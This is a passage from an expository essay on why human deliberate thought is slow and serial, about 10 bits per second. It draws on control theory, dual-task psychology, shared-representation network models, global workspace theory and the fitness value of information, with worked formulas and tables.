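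The chip argument, like Levy and Baxter's, therefore favours many slow cells. But an engineer short of energy wouldn't send everything through one slow stage, because speed is worth the extra power for work that can't be divided. This is why many phone chips have a few fast cores alongside several slow ones. If a serial stage used 1% of a chip's power, doubling its speed under the cube rule would raise its use to 8% of the chip's original power. The whole chip would use 7% more power, and any job held up by that stage would finish in as little as half the time.

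This argument assumes that the serial stage is small. Nobody knows how much of the brain deliberate choice takes up, and if it is most of the brain, speeding it up would use far more energy. Even so, a need to save energy favors doing many things at once, which people can't do when they think deliberately.

### Why delay is worse than speed for stability

A feedback controller's gain is the size of its correction relative to the error it measures. Suppose a room is 8 degrees too warm and a controller with a gain of 1 removes the whole measured error each minute. The room reaches the right temperature after one minute. If the thermometer reading is a minute old, however, the same controller keeps correcting errors that it has already removed:

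| Minutes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, no delay | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain 1, one-minute delay | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Gain ½, one-minute delay | 8 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

In the second row, the temperature swings between 8 degrees too warm and 8 degrees too cold forever. In the third row, halving the gain makes the swings die away. In this simple system, with a delay of *d* minutes, the gain has to stay below 2 sin[π/(4*d* + 2)]. That limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a one-minute delay and only about 0.15 with a ten-minute delay.

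Instability here comes from correcting strongly on old information, not from speed itself. A controller that measures and responds sooner can safely make stronger corrections. Control stability alone would therefore be a reason to think faster.

Feedback also has a limit that no choice of gain can remove. Let *S(ω)* be the factor by which a controller multiplies disturbances that repeat at frequency *ω*. A value of ½ means it halves them, and a value of 2 means it doubles them. If the thing under control is stable when left alone, and the controller's response fades quickly enough at high frequencies, then

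*∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0*

over all frequencies from zero upwards. This is Bode's integral, after the American engineer Hendrik Bode. It means that halving the slow disturbances over some range of frequencies requires doubling faster ones over a range of the same width, or amplifying them by about 7% over a range ten times as wide. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, discuss a closely related limit, which engineers call the waterbed effect because pushing down one side raises the other.

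Del Giudice and Crespi give the example of a thermostat that is extremely good at cancelling the slow change in temperature between day and night, but can start to oscillate if someone keeps turning another heater on and off every few minutes. They add that the biologist Hiroaki Kitano has speculated that biological systems conserve fragility in a similar way, though nobody had explored this thoroughly. The rule is exact only for simple feedback systems, and it doesn't favour slowness, because a controller that works over a wider range of frequencies can spread the amplification more thinly.

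### How many bits it takes to balance a pole

Some things are unstable when left alone. If someone balances a pole on their palm, a slight tilt grows until the pole falls, unless the hand keeps moving underneath it. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate of information that a controller needs to prevent this. If a small error grows in proportion to *e*^(*λt*), the rate must be greater than

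*R = λ / ln 2* bits per second.

Uncertainty about the pole's position doubles every (ln 2)/*λ* seconds, and each bit halves it, so the controller needs at least one bit per doubling. If a system is unstable in several independent ways, the minimum rates add. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the equivalent minimum for systems that change in steps, which is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors.

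For a light pole, Leong and Doyle's model gives *λ* = √(*g*/*l*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *l* is the effective length. For a pole with all its weight at the tip, this is the full length. Short poles fall faster, so they need more information:

| Effective length | An error doubles every | Minimum rate | Minimum amplification of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 0.22 seconds | 4.5 bits/s | 2.6 times |
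| 20 centimetres | 0.10 seconds | 10 bits/s | 8 times |
| 10 centimetres | 0.07 seconds | 14 bits/s | 20 times |

A uniform stick has an effective length of two-thirds of its real length, so a one-metre stick needs at least 5.5 bits per second and a 10-centimetre stick needs at least 17.5.

Delay explains why people can't balance short sticks better than a thinking speed of 10 bits per second does. The theorem assumes no noise or delay. The last column comes from Leong and Doyle's result that a controller with a delay of *τ* seconds must multiply some errors in its measurements by at least *e*^(*λτ*). They use a delay of 0.3 seconds, which they consider typical for this task. With that delay, the controller has to amplify some noise 20-fold for the 10-centimetre pole, no matter how many bits per second it handles.

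Where people look also matters. In the same model, the minimum amplification is nearly six times higher for someone who looks only at the middle of a one-metre pole than for someone who looks at the tip. Balancing the pole while looking at its middle is therefore harder than balancing a pole half as long while looking at its tip. The brain can make a task easier by choosing better information, without getting any faster.

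The data-rate theorem sets only a minimum rate, so it gives a reason for a controller to handle more bits but none to handle fewer. Its bits also differ from those in the conscious rate. The tiny corrections of a hand balancing a pole are mostly not deliberate, reportable choices, although Leong and Doyle think that balancing does use vision and conscious thought.

### How much information precision requires

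The data-rate theorem gives the amount of information needed to stop errors growing without limit, but not the amount needed to keep them small. It also doesn't cover systems that drift at random without running away. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that covers these cases. If the controller were switched off for an instant, the system would start to drift, and an observer would become less certain of its state. The controller needs information at least as fast as that uncertainty would grow.

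One of their examples is a switch that flips at random between right and wrong. If it flips *γ* times per second on average and the controller keeps it right for a fraction *p* of the time, the minimum rate is

*R = γ (2p − 1) log₂ [p / (1 − p)]* bits per second.

A switch that flips once a second would be in the right position half the time if left alone. To keep it right 70% of the time, a controller needs at least 0.5 bits of information per second, rising to 2.5 for 90%, 6.5 for 99% and 9.9 for 99.9%. The controller that needs the least information occasionally flips the switch from right to wrong, because avoiding that mistake entirely would require more information about the switch's state.

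These rates trace an efficient frontier between information and performance, along which better control again needs more bits. Simple organisms can get by on very little information. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria steer towards food using roughly a hundredth of a bit per second.

The result also gives a minimum for energy, at least when the controller's actions depend only on its own internal state. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, far less than nerve cells use to send one. But the limit is for holding a system steady. Thinking through a problem looks more like moving a system to a new state within a fixed time, which Leighton and colleagues leave for future work.

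### Fast reflexes and slow plans

A mountain biker on a trail has to handle both bends, which are visible in advance, and bumps, which the rider usually feels only after hitting them. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019; published in PNAS in 2021) turned this into a driving game to study how nervous systems combine fast and slow control. Four people used a gaming wheel to follow a winding trail down a screen. In some trials, a motor pushed the wheel for half a second at a time to imitate bumps.

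When bends and bumps occurred together, the steering error resembled the sum of the errors from bends alone and bumps alone, with a correlation of 0.57. Nakahira and colleagues conclude that they can analyse reflexes and planning as separate layers of control. Their conclusion is reasonable but tentative, because the study had only four participants and a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

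In another experiment, they delayed the effect of the wheel by up to 0.4 seconds or showed the trail up to 0.8 seconds ahead. They also restricted the wheel to between 1 and 7 bits per unit of time, so that people could steer only coarsely. The errors due to delay and coarse steering added up in roughly the way that their model predicted. In the model, the worst error for disturbances of a given size is at least

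*max(0, T) + 1 / (2ᴿ − 1)*

*T* is the delay that remains after subtracting any advance warning, and *R* is the number of bits per unit of time. Each extra bit roughly halves the error due to coarseness, while extra delay adds error in direct proportion. Nakahira and colleagues then assumed that extra bits add delay. With the relation they chose, the minimum error is 0.14 at 3 bits, 0.03 at 5 and 0.11 at 7. The best design therefore uses an intermediate information rate, and raising the rate further makes control worse.

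This trade-off applies to nerves because a nerve of a given thickness can hold either a few thick, fast axons or many thin ones that together carry more information. The nerve that reports head movements from the inner ear has about 20,000 axons with an average diameter of 3 micrometres, and the eyes respond to its signals after about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million axons averaging 0.6 micrometres, and visual feedback takes about 100 milliseconds. Readers can see the difference by waving a hand in front of their eyes while holding their head still. The hand blurs at one or two swings per second. If they keep the hand still and shake their head instead, it blurs only above about 20 swings per second.

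In the model, a fast, coarse layer and a slow, precise one outperform two identical layers with the same resources. This convincingly explains why a body would have both quick reflexes and slow planning. An animal could manage with a slow planner because its reflexes keep it upright, which gives the planner more time to respond.

But the planner in this model is slow only in that its signals arrive late. Its data rate is higher than the reflex layer's, and Nakahira and colleagues note that engineers usually give the planning layer more processing power as well. Conscious thought has both late signals and a low data rate. Layered control explains why deliberation can tolerate delay, but it predicts that the planner handles more bits than the reflexes do, which nobody has found in people.

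### What carries over to brains

The limits on delay and data rate are mathematical, so they apply whenever a brain controls a body that behaves roughly as the models assume. The brain can get around some of the delay by using an efference copy, a duplicate of the command sent to the muscles, to predict the result of a movement before sensory feedback arrives. *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* points out that top table-tennis players swing the racket in under 200 milliseconds. Visual feedback takes about 160 milliseconds to reach the arm, so feedback alone can't steer the stroke.

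Engineers' layers correspond less closely to parts of the brain. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* argues that the brain's subsystems constrain one another in both directions and on different timescales, so the brain isn't a strict hierarchy in which higher parts command lower ones. A planner and a reflex loop that are separate in an engineer's diagram may therefore not occupy separate places in the brain.

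The idea that a faster mind would become unstable is mostly an analogy. Brain tissue can become unstable in the sense control engineers use, and Del Giudice and Crespi discuss epilepsy as an example. The same inhibitory circuits that keep brain activity steady can trigger seizures when disturbed in particular ways, and cells called astrocytes help to prevent this. Faster thought might require stronger excitation and so bring the brain closer to a seizure. That would be a trade-off between speed and control stability, but none of these sources provides evidence that faster thought requires a higher gain. The equations for thermostats and poles also don't cover losing track of a goal.

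The most relevant theoretical result comes from genetics. In 2012 Vakulenko and Radulescu showed that a centralized network of genes that regulate one another can be both flexible, with many states to switch between, and robust against random disturbances, but only if it runs slowly. The inner brain looks a little like such a network, since it can turn to almost any subject and usually isn't thrown off by small disturbances. If the result held for nerve cells, it would be the best engineering argument for slow thought, because it would connect slowness to a property that minds clearly have. However, Del Giudice and Crespi suggest only that it may have implications for neural networks, and even a proof that a network must be slow wouldn't tell us whether it should run at 10 bits per second or 10,000.

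### Machines that act faster

Zheng and Meister noted in 2024 that when programs play StarCraft against people in tournaments, the organisers limit them to a rate of actions that a person can sustain. They also expect roads to be rebuilt one day for vehicles that process information at kilobits per second. By 2026, the fastest commercial language models produced well over 100 words per second, which is more than 500 bits per second by the arithmetic used for the typist, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. These models use much more power than a brain, since a single AI chip can draw several hundred watts. Their speed shows that no general law of computation limits a system to 10 bits per second, but it doesn't show that a 20-watt brain made of nerve cells could go much faster.

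## Why can people pursue only one train of thought at a time?

A shortage of energy favours a brain that does many things at once, each slowly. The senses work roughly like this, but deliberate thought doesn't. People who try to add 48 and 35 while multiplying 17 by 6 solve one problem and then the other, or switch back and forth and lose their place.

### The wait for a second answer

Psychologists study this limit with tasks so easy that any interference between them is surprising. *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control* describes the usual experiment, in which a person does two tasks in quick succession, each with only two possible answers. The person might press a key to show whether a tone was high or low, then say whether a letter was A or B. The experimenter varies the gap between the tone and the letter. The first answer usually takes the same time whatever the gap,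 but the second gets slower as the gap shrinks, a delay called the psychological refractory period. According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, it can reach half a second or more even when the first task is only pressing a button. A driver who braked half a second late at 30 miles per hour would need about 7 more metres to stop.

The standard explanation divides each task into perceiving the stimulus, selecting a response and carrying it out. *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* reports that the brain can mostly perceive and move in parallel, but selects responses one at a time. Suppose that in both tasks perception takes 100 milliseconds, selection 200 and movement 100, so that either task alone takes 400. If both stimuli arrive together, the first task occupies the selection stage from 100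 to 300 milliseconds. The second has to wait until 300, and its answer comes at 600. In general, the second response time is

*RT₂ = max(P₁ + S₁ − G, P₂) + S₂ + M₂*

*P*, *S* and *M* are the times for perception, selection and movement in each task, and *G* is the gap between the stimuli.

| Gap between stimuli | 0 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second response time | 600 ms | 500 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms |

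This model predicts that if the letter is faint and takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive, the second answer will come 50 milliseconds later when the gap is long. With no gap, it should come no later, because the brain does the extra work while the second task is waiting anyway. If selecting the answer takes 50 milliseconds longer, the delay should appear whatever the gap. *Delays without Mistakes* calls experiments that vary the stages in this way the most convincing psychological evidence for a serial stage.

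Paul Dux, René Marois and colleagues looked for this stage with fast fMRI scans in 2006. They concluded that an area towards the back of the lateral prefrontal cortex could not process two such decisions at once. This is good evidence about where the queue forms, but it doesn't explain why there is one.

### The outer brain, the inner brain and the spare neurons

Zheng and Meister attribute much of the slowness of thought to the fact that people can pursue only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters follow one possible move several moves ahead, judge the position and then try another, although following all these lines at once would give them a huge advantage when time is limited. At a party, people follow only one conversation at a time, although the ear processes many pitches in parallel and overhearing a hundred conversations would be more informative.

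The outer brain works in parallel. The primary visual cortex has about 10,000 modules of about 100,000 nerve cells each, and each module analyses its own small patch of the scene. The inner brain combines goals, memories and a few facts about the present to decide what to do next. The two are made of very similar tissue, which is hard to explain if they work so differently. The prefrontal cortex has about as many cells as the primary visual cortex, roughly a billion, but researchers often summarise its activity with two or three numbers.

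Zheng and Meister suspect that the activity looks simple because the experiments are simple, whereas real behaviour changes quickly. Making tea takes 45 brief subtasks, and a driver glances from windscreen to dashboard to mirror and uses each view differently. They speculate that the prefrontal cortex might contain thousands of small modules, each for one such "microtask". If so, the inner brain needs its billion cells to store a large repertoire, even though it uses little of it at any moment.

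They also reject the explanations that nerve cells are too noisy or that the brain uses too many of them as spare copies. A single fibre in the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond, and many types of nerve cell in the fruit fly come as a single pair, one on each side of the brain.

The remaining hardware explanation is that the brain has too few cells to pursue several trains of thought at once. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 nerve cells that reproduces many features of how monkeys make simple visual decisions. By their figures, about a hundred such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of visual cortex. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, used 650,000 artificial neurons, about as many as there are nerve cells in a few square millimetres of cortex.

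These comparisons make a simple shortage of cells an implausible explanation. But the decision circuit makes one kind of decision, and AlexNet does one job after training on about a million photographs, while a person can take up a new task within seconds of hearing the instructions. Perhaps running many thoughts at once would take few extra cells but a great deal of extra learning.

### Why tasks that share parts get in each other's way

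Jonathan Cohen, a neuroscientist at Princeton, has long doubted that the mind works like a computer with a single processor. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads*, he asks why a prefrontal cortex with 30 billion nerve cells can't do two sums at once. That figure is too high, since Lennie counted 19 billion in the whole cortex, but the question would still apply with one billion. In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, Musslick and Cohen (2021) answer that people do one task at a time because their tasks share representations, the patterns of brain activity that stand for things like colours and words.

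For example, imagine a card with the word GREEN in red ink. A person can respond to the colour or the word, with the voice or the hand, which makes four tasks:

| | Voice | Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | say "red" | press the red key |
| Word | say "green" | press the green key |

In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues compare two small networks that can name a colour, read a word aloud, and press a key for either. In the shared network, one group of units represents colours and another represents words, and both groups connect to the voice and the hand. If this network sees the word "green" printed in red and has to say the colour while pressing the key for the word, both groups and both outputs have to be active. The voice and the hand then each receive "red" from the colour group and "green" from the word group. The two tasks use different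 inputs and outputs, but they interfere because the network can also read words aloud and press keys for colours. A network that had learned only these two tasks could do both at once.

The other network has a separate group of units for each task. It can say "red" while pressing the green key, but it needs eight internal units and 16 connections instead of four units and eight connections. The difference grows with the number of tasks. With ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output, a network with shared representations needs ten groups, whereas one with separate representations needs a hundred. The separate network also learns more slowly, because practice at one task doesn't help it learn another. In the shared network, practice at naming colours improves the colour group, which the key-pressing task also uses.

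On this account, people can pursue only one train of thought at a time because different tasks use the same mental representations. Sharing representations makes tasks quicker to learn and lets people use what they know more flexibly, but it also makes tasks interfere with each other when done at once. Cognitive control prevents this interference by limiting which tasks run at the same time.

In a 1975 experiment by Shaffer, people learned fairly quickly to repeat speech aloud while copying a written text on a typewriter. But they found it virtually impossible to type the speech while reading the text aloud, even after extensive practice. Both pairs of tasks use the ears, eyes, voice and hands. Musslick and colleagues explain that typing dictated words requires turning sounds into spellings, and reading aloud requires turning spellings into sounds, so both tasks need the same two sets of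 representations for different words.

Musslick and Cohen extend the idea to vision. If the brain uses the same cells to represent the colour of every object, then when someone sees a red car and a grey house at once, the activity of those cells doesn't show which one is red. Attending to one object at a time prevents the mix-up. This may be why people take longer to find a red T among green Ts and red Ls when there are more letters to check.

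### Why a bigger network doesn't help much

Earlier theories of shared resources risked being circular, because psychologists inferred a shared resource from the interference between two tasks and then used that resource to explain the interference. In *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2021) avoid this by predicting interference from the tasks' structure. They trained 400 networks on between 4 and 30 tasks and calculated, for each network, the size of the largest set of tasks that should not conflict, directly or through a third task. Accuracy fell as soon as a network had to do more tasks at once than this. In further simulations, they could also estimate this size from the network's activity while it did each task alone.

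They then calculated what happens in very large networks. The largest set of compatible tasks grows in proportion to the network's size, so a brain with billions of cells should contain many tasks that it could do together. But the tasks that a situation calls for are rarely such a set. In a simple case where any two tasks have the same chance *d* of conflicting, the probability that *n* randomly chosen tasks can all run together is about

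*P = (1 − d)^[n(n − 1)/2]*

because *n* tasks form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and every pair has to be free of conflict. The size of the network does not appear in the formula. If the tasks are only worth doing when all of them succeed, as when juggling several balls, the average number of successes is *n* × *P*:

| Tasks attempted at once | Successes if 20% of pairs conflict | Successes if 50% of pairs conflict |
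|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.005 |

When more than half of all pairs of tasks conflict, doing one task at a time is the best policy, however large the network. This is a convincing reason why a huge brain might work serially. But the result depends on the all-or-nothing reward and on the fraction of pairs that conflict, which nobody has measured in people. When partial success counts, as when someone drives while listening to a friend, Petri and colleagues found that attempting more tasks still increases the total reward, but by less and less.

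Other models predict a much higher limit than people have. Musslick and colleagues describe simulations by Feng and colleagues in which the best number of simultaneous tasks levelled off at about 10 to 30, regardless of network size. Feng and colleagues suggested that more realistic networks would have a lower limit. *A graph theoretic approach to multitasking* proves that more sharing reduces multitasking capacity in any architecture, but also shows that networks with random-like connections can multitask quite well.

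### When learning quickly is worth working serially

Sharing representations is a sensible choice only if faster learning is worth more than doing several tasks at once. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, compared the two for an ideal agent that earns one point for each correct answer. If it uses shared representations, it has to do the tasks in sequence, which loses it *C* points on the second task, 2*C* on the third and so on. Separate representations avoid this loss but take longer to learn. The two strategies are equally good when

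*C = 2E[α](1 − T/B) / E[α(α − 1)]*

*α* is the number of tasks the agent faces at once, and *E* means the average. *T* is the agent's expected number of successes on each task over the whole period with separate representations, and *B* is the same number with shared representations. In the simulations, the agent faced a single task 70% of the time and two, three or four tasks 10% of the time each, so the formula reduces to *C* = 1.6 × (1 − *T*/*B*).

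Each simulation lasted 1,000 trials. If the agent masters the shared representations at around trial 200 and the separate ones at around trial 600, it can expect about 800 successes with the shared ones and 400 with the separate ones. It should therefore work serially unless it loses more than 0.8 points for each place in the queue. With 10,000 trials, the threshold drops to about 0.07 points, so almost any penalty for delay justifies learning the separate representations.

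Sagiv and colleagues found that, under a wide range of conditions, their agent gave up the better long-run solution to learn faster. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deep networks that learned more complex tasks. This trade-off explains why new tasks need full attention and why some become automatic after years of practice.

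It is less clear why an accountant with decades of practice still can't do two sums at once. Musslick and Cohen would presumably answer that arithmetic relies on general-purpose representations, such as those for language, and that too many tasks use these for the brain to easily set aside a copy for each. A central prediction of their account is that the more a new task shares representations with another, the more the two should interfere and the longer people should take to switch between them. But they acknowledge that nobody had directly tested this.

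If the account is right, people think serially because of a trade-off mainly between learning quickly and doing several things at once, not between speed and energy. Energy might still play a part, because a brain with separate machinery for every task would need more tissue and more energy to maintain it.

### Holding a goal and letting it go

A person who does one task at a time has to switch between tasks, which creates a conflict between cognitive stability and flexibility. Musslick and Cohen describe a model with two units, one for each task. Each unit excites itself and inhibits the other, so the network settles into one of two stable states, called attractors.

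The essentials fit in one equation. Let *x* be +1 when the mind is wholly on one task, such as reading a report, and −1 when it is wholly on the other, such as answering the telephone. Then

*dx/dt = −x + tanh(gx + u)*

Here *u* is the push from outside, and *g* is how strongly the current goal sustains itself. The function tanh keeps the total between −1 and +1. When *g* is above 1 and there is no push, the system has two stable states, and a higher *g* makes both wells deeper. Time is in units of the network's own response time:

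| Self-support *g* | Smallest lasting push that dislodges the goal | Time to reach the halfway point when the push is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 4.9 |

A mind with a deep well ignores a push of 1, which is useful if the push is chatter in the next room but bad if it is a fire alarm. It also takes about six times as long as a mind with a shallow well to respond to the larger push of 1.5. The equation does not distinguish between distractions and instructions, so any setting that protects the mind from distractions also makes it resist instructions.

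Musslick and Cohen report simulations in which models with shallower wells earned more reward when tasks changed more often. Such models also best explained the behaviour of people who had to switch tasks frequently. This may be why people rarely concentrate as hard as they can, since someone who did would be slow to notice that something else had become more important.

This seems to be the most plausible way in which stability could slow thought. A mind that moves quickly between steps can't hold any of them firmly, so it should be easier to distract. But the experiments measure how people switch between tasks, not how fast they think within one. The brain could also avoid much of the conflict through what Musslick and Cohen call gating, which makes the well shallow only when a switch is due. *Task-control adaptation in task switching* notes that researchers still dispute whether stability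 and flexibility trade off at all, and the results of Geddert and colleagues suggest that the trade-off isn't strict.

### One thought for the whole brain

According to global workspace theory, the limit comes from consciousness itself. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues later described how nerve cells might implement it. In the theory, many specialised processes, such as recognising faces or parsing speech, run unconsciously and in parallel. They compete for access to a network of cells with long fibres that connect distant parts of the cortex. When the activity representing one piece of information becomes strong enough, it sustains itself, spreads through the network and suppresses competing activity. Dehaene and colleagues call this sudden spread "ignition". The information is then available to the rest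 of the brain, so the person can describe, remember and act on it.

A workspace of this kind can hold only one content at a time because the winning content suppresses the others. The theory is less specific about why a brain would need such strict competition. Musslick and Cohen's account suggests that without it, two contents in the same network could get mixed up, like the colours of the car and the house.

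*Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* makes a similar argument about symbols. A word has to mean the same thing whether a person hears it or reads it, so the streams from the ears and the eyes must converge on a common pathway, which allows only one operation at a time. On this view, the bottleneck is essential to how the human brain uses symbols rather than a flaw that evolution could have removed. This is a proposal, not an experimental finding, and the last step doesn't follow. A common code explains why thoughts need the same format, but not why the brain has only one place to work on them. The processors in a modern computer all use the same symbols, but they can run many programs at once.

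The evidence for the workspace itself is also mixed. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a test of global workspace theory against a rival theory. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they viewed pictures. Global workspace theory predicted a second ignition when a picture disappeared, but the researchers mostly did not find one. They did find that activity in the frontal cortex carried information about what people were seeing, as the theory predicts, though it lacked some details of the pictures.

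### Can practice remove the limit?

If the limit were a fixed part of the brain, practice should not remove it. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* calls the bottleneck "virtually immutable", but Musslick and Cohen cite experiments in which practicing two tasks together shortened the delay, and one in which practice eliminated it.

A fixed bottleneck can explain this. By the formula for the second response time, the longest wait in the earlier example equals the time it takes to select the first response. If practice cuts that time from 200 to 50 milliseconds, the wait can't exceed 50 milliseconds. If the second stimulus also takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive than the first, the wait disappears, even though the brain still selects one response at a time. So a missing delay doesn't prove that the brain made two decisions in parallel.

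Others think people process tasks one at a time partly by choice. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* contrasts the fixed bottleneck with accounts in which people decide to process tasks serially. Musslick and Cohen think people do this to avoid interference, and that practicing two tasks together gradually gives each its own representations. As evidence, they cite experiments in which the benefit of practice transferred to similar tasks but not to very different ones.

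Brain scans have given conflicting answers about how training helps people do two tasks at once. In 2009 Dux, Marois and colleagues found that prefrontal cells processed each task faster after training, so that one could follow the other more quickly, but did not divide into separate groups for the two tasks. Musslick and Cohen cite a later study in which the separation of the tasks' activity patterns predicted how much people improved. Both changes could happen, at different stages of practice or in different brain regions.

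Neither result shows that practice can let people think about two new problems at once. The experiments used simple tasks that participants rehearsed many times, whereas deliberate thought is most useful for problems people haven't rehearsed.

### From one thought at a time to 10 bits per second

Doing one thing at a time doesn't have to be slow, since a single processor in a computer can carry out billions of instructions per second. The information throughput depends on three quantities:

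*R = nb/t*

Theories of shared representations, global workspace theory and theories of a fixed bottleneck are all attempts to explain why the number of trains of thought, *n*, is 1. None of them predicts the information in each step (*b*, in bits) or the time each step takes (*t*, in seconds).

The champion card memoriser took about a quarter of a second per card and gained about 4.3 bits from each. A fast typist takes about half a second per word, and each word carries about 5 bits. Their rates are within the usual range because each step takes a few tenths of a second and carries a few bits. If each step took ten milliseconds, a person pursuing one train of thought would process several hundred bits per second.

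The model of stability and flexibility does include time, so it could in principle predict how long a step takes. If the network's response time is 50 milliseconds, leaving a deep well takes about 250 milliseconds and leaving a shallow one about 40. The 250 milliseconds is close to the champion's time per card, but changing the well's depth or the response time could produce almost any figure. The match would therefore be evidence for the model only if researchers measured both independently.

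A limit of one train of thought also doesn't determine the total rate at which people express information if practised people can combine tasks. Someone who repeated speech at 13 bits per second while typing at 10 would express 23 bits per second. Shaffer's participants combined these kinds of tasks, though perhaps at lower speeds, and much of their performance may have been automatic rather than deliberate.

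## Would faster thought have helped our ancestors survive?

Neither the energy that thinking uses nor the limit of one train of thought explains why people manage about 10 bits per second and not 20 or 100. Zheng and Meister suggest that ancestors who thought faster may not have had more surviving children than their neighbours, because 10 bits per second was enough for their ecological niche, the food, enemies and surroundings that made up their way of life. They add that everyday life feels so slow that some people seek out fast video games, skiing or mountain biking, because reaching their mental limit is rewarding in itself. Slow animals get into trouble mainly when their niche meets a faster one, as when a snail crosses a highway.

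### An answer that fits any speed

Zheng and Meister admit that the answer is tautological, because every living species thinks fast enough to have survived so far. It would be just as true if people thought at 1 bit per second or 1,000. Testing it would require measuring how quickly a species needs to make choices in its way of life, separately from how quickly it makes them, and then checking whether the two match. If they do, a bird that catches other birds in flight should have a higher throughput than a close relative that eats carrion.

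It is hard to say how fast our ancestors needed to think. Suppose a predator charges a person from 30 metres away at 15 metres per second. Choosing one of 32 directions to run takes 5 bits, or half a second at 10 bits per second. At 20 bits per second, the choice would take a quarter of a second, and the predator would be almost 4 metres further away when the person started to run. That might occasionally save a life, although a reflex would probably start the person moving first. So there is no speed above which faster thought would have been useless. How much speed was enough depends on how often such moments occurred and on what people would have lost the rest of the time by thinking faster.

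### What a bit is worth

Biologists can measure the value of information by how much it improves an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) defines the value of a cue as the greatest loss of fitness that natural selection would favour in exchange for the ability to detect the cue and respond to it. The number of bits alone doesn't determine this value. The time of sunrise on Mars carries as much information as the time of sunrise on Earth, but almost no animal can use it.

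In one of their examples, an organism must develop into one of two forms before it knows whether the year will be wet or dry. The wet-year form has a fitness of 5 in a wet year and 1 in a dry one, and the dry-year form has 1 and 3. If nine years in ten are wet, always choosing the wet-year form gives an average of 4.6, and a perfect forecast raises this to 4.8. If half of all years are wet, a perfect forecast raises the average from 3 to 4. The forecast carries about twice as much information in the second case (1 bit instead of 0.47) but adds five times as much fitness. A vague forecast may add nothing. If it only ever moves the chance of a wet year between 50% and 95%, the wet-year form is always the better choice, because it has the higher average whenever that chance is above one in three.

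Averages over a single year can mislead when a drought hits every member of a population at once, because one disastrous year can end a lineage. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues therefore also measure how fast a lineage grows over many generations. They prove that, on a logarithmic scale, a cue can add at most the mutual information between it and the environment to that growth rate. It may add less, or nothing.

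Returns often diminish as well. Wagner (2007), in *From bit to it*, calculated how fast a yeast cell could grow if it sensed the concentration of a nutrient more or less accurately. With *I* bits of information about the nutrient, the cell's growth falls short of the maximum by a fraction

*s = 2^−(I + 1)*

so each extra bit halves what the cell is still losing:

| Bits about the nutrient | Growth, as a share of the maximum | Added by the last bit |
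|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 75% | 25 points |
| 2 | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 93.8% | 6.3 points |
| 4 | 96.9% | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 98.4% | 1.6 points |
| 6 | 99.2% | 0.8 points |

Wagner's formula assumes that sensing uses no resources. If the machinery for each bit instead uses up 1% of the maximum growth, the best number of bits is 5. A sixth would make the cell more accurate, but would add less growth than it uses up. If each bit uses up 2%, the best number is 4. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* makes the general point that information never lowers an organism's expected fitness when getting it takes no resources, but that ignorance can be better when getting it does take resources.

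In *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025) found diminishing returns from information in a different model, in which a population's environment switches between two states. But returns don't always diminish steadily. If organisms survive only by matching their environment, which is equally likely to be any of ten, a tenth of the population survives without information and a fifth with 1 bit. Each further bit doubles the survivors until no uncertainty is left, after which more information doesn't help.

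One weak ability can limit the value of another. In Wagner's calculations, a yeast cell that senses ammonium badly gains almost nothing from sensing glucose well, because ammonium limits its growth. Likewise, thinking faster would have done little for a hunter limited by slow legs or poor eyesight.

### Why did selection stop?

Faster thought should have helped our ancestors escape predators, catch prey and compete with rivals. Rivals matter most for the niche argument, because other people are a large part of the human niche and their speed of thought isn't fixed. In a negotiation, a fight or a competition for a mate, it helps to think faster than the other person, however slow both are. So even in a niche slow enough for everyone to survive, the fastest thinkers could still have an advantage.

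Selection for faster thought might have stopped anyway for three reasons. The present speed may be an optimum, where the drawbacks of more speed would outweigh its benefits. There may be a constraint, meaning that no available mutation leads to a faster mind that works. Or selection may be too weak, because the advantage of thinking faster is so small that variants spread by chance.

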